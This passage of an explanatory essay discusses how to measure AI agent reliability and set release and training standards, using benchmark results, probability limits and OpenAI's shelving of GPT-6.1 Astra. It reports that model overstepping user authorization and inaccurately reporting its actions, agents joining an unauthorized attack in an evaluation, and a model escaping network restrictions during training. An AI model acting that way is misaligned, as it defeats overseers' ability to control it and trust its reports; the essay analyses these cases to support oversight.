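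Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often failed on tasks they had already solved. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

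Recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but their confidence ratings may still not show which tasks they failed. An agent that always rates its confidence at 80% and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding what to check. On the airline tasks, most models' ratings were about that uninformative. Companies that plan to send only doubtful cases to a human should therefore test whether the agent's ratings identify those cases.

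The researchers' combined score would make a poor release standard by itself. Princeton's *Benchmark*, the online results table for GAIA, lists an agent that answered only 25.7% of questions correctly but scored 0.82 for overall reliability. The most accurate agent answered 79.2% correctly and scored only slightly higher, at 0.84. The agent with the highest reliability score, 0.85, lost 23% of its accuracy when the researchers reworded the questions. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that users look at the individual measures relevant to their purpose.

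They also keep safety out of the combined score, so that averaging can't hide rare but serious harm. The table shows why with results for two OpenAI models, taken from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Airline tasks | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed correctly | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability score | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| No rule broken | 94.9% | 93.6% |

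The newer model completed far more tasks but broke rules about as often. With only 26 tasks, the small difference in rule-breaking could easily be chance. The newer model followed the rules in 93.6% of tasks, so it broke a rule in about one in 16. At that rate, it would break a rule 640 times a day for an airline with 10,000 daily requests.

These results come from two tests, each run with one software setup, and from models older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that their measures might stop mattering if accuracy became high enough. They put that level at 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that act alone where the stakes are high, and they don't think current agents are on track to reach it. Reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising at a constant rate, but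 they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

Their figure is a judgment, and the right one depends on how much harm each failure does. An agent that handles a million refunds a year will get 1,000 wrong at 99.9% reliability and 10 wrong at 99.999%. If a wrong refund costs $50 to correct, the stricter standard saves $49,500 a year, which may be less than the engineering costs. If the same agent could delete the airline's bookings, even one deletion a year would be too many. A company should set one limit for wrong refunds and a far lower one for deletions.

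### Failures that no person could cause

Human employees also pay out wrong refunds and delete databases, so a company could in principle count how often they do and use that rate as a baseline for agents. But employee records provide no baseline for some failures, such as many copies of an agent failing together. In July 2026, about 700 agents in a single evaluation joined the same unauthorized attack, which is evidence that this can happen.

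A regulator can still limit such failures by basing the standard on the harm they could cause instead of on the person who used to do the job. Some people propose a maximum yearly probability of catastrophe for the most capable AI models, similar to HSE's limit of one accident with 50 or more deaths in 5,000 years. Extending HSE's limit to a million deaths gives a yearly probability of one in 100 million on the gentler slope described earlier, and one in 2 trillion on the steeper one. If ten companies each ran five such models and shared the gentler limit equally, as aviation divides its limit among failure conditions, each model would be allowed one catastrophe in 5 billion years.

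Such a limit would make companies state how much risk they consider acceptable. It could also settle a decision when experts disagree widely. If one expert put the yearly chance of catastrophe from a model at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, both estimates would far exceed the limit, so the model would fail.

The objection is that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well enough to show that a model meets the standard. By the failure-free test used for cars, showing with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million years without a catastrophe. A few years without one would barely change anyone's confidence, as with the aircraft test flights described earlier.

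The case for a very low probability of failure must therefore rest more on argument than on counting failures. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) expect a "massive increase in rigour and evidence" from the case for everyday reliability to the case for the reliability aviation achieves. They write that an argument can draw on direct measurements of the system where uncertainty is low, but that its support may be structural and theoretical where uncertainty is extreme.

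They would require the person who approves a system to write down, in a form others can test, what they understand about the system and its safety case, what they don't, and whether the gaps matter. They applied this to an imaginary robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The company would need a safety case for the AI model itself, which they say developers don't currently give customers. They haven't yet tried their tests on real decision-makers, and a person could understand a risk well and still accept too much of it.

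OpenAI uses capability thresholds, which are easier to check than probabilities. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find new weaknesses in secure systems and work out how to attack them without human help. Testers don't need to know how likely a catastrophe is to find out whether a model can do this. But reaching the threshold only shows that the model needs strong safeguards, and someone still has to decide how often those safeguards may fail. A probability limit, even one based on rough estimates, could help with that decision.

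### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorized without asking, and it didn't always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

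Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone than its predecessor to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

AI agents face a trade-off between finishing tasks and overstepping, which resembles the one between missed disease and false alarms. An agent that asks permission for everything never oversteps but saves no work, while one that never asks finishes more tasks but oversteps more often. If a single success rate had been the only measure, GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence would have counted in its favor. OpenAI seems to have applied separate conditions, so that doing better on one did not make up for doing worse on another.

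The decision is encouraging because it delayed a product OpenAI wanted to sell. But the news reports don't give the rate at which the model overstepped, or the rate that would have been acceptable. The model was compared partly with the previous one, which is a convenient baseline but a weak one if it also oversteps too often. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations.

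A developer could publish a limit on how often its model takes unauthorized actions, then test the model against it. If the model completes 3,000 varied tasks without overstepping, the developer can be 95% confident that it oversteps on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such tasks. A product that handles 10 million tasks a day would need a much lower limit, since even a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 100 unauthorized actions a day. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 tasks without overstepping, but computers can run many of them at once, so the test is far more practical than driving a car for billions of miles. The result applies only to tasks like those in the test, so the developer would have to include tempting shortcuts and obstacles of the kind that led GPT-6.1 Astra to overstep.

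A standard that applies only at release would also come too late for some failures. Mint reported that on September 20 a different OpenAI model, which was meant to work offline, got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Developers need limits for training and testing as well, including a maximum time between an alert and a shutdown.
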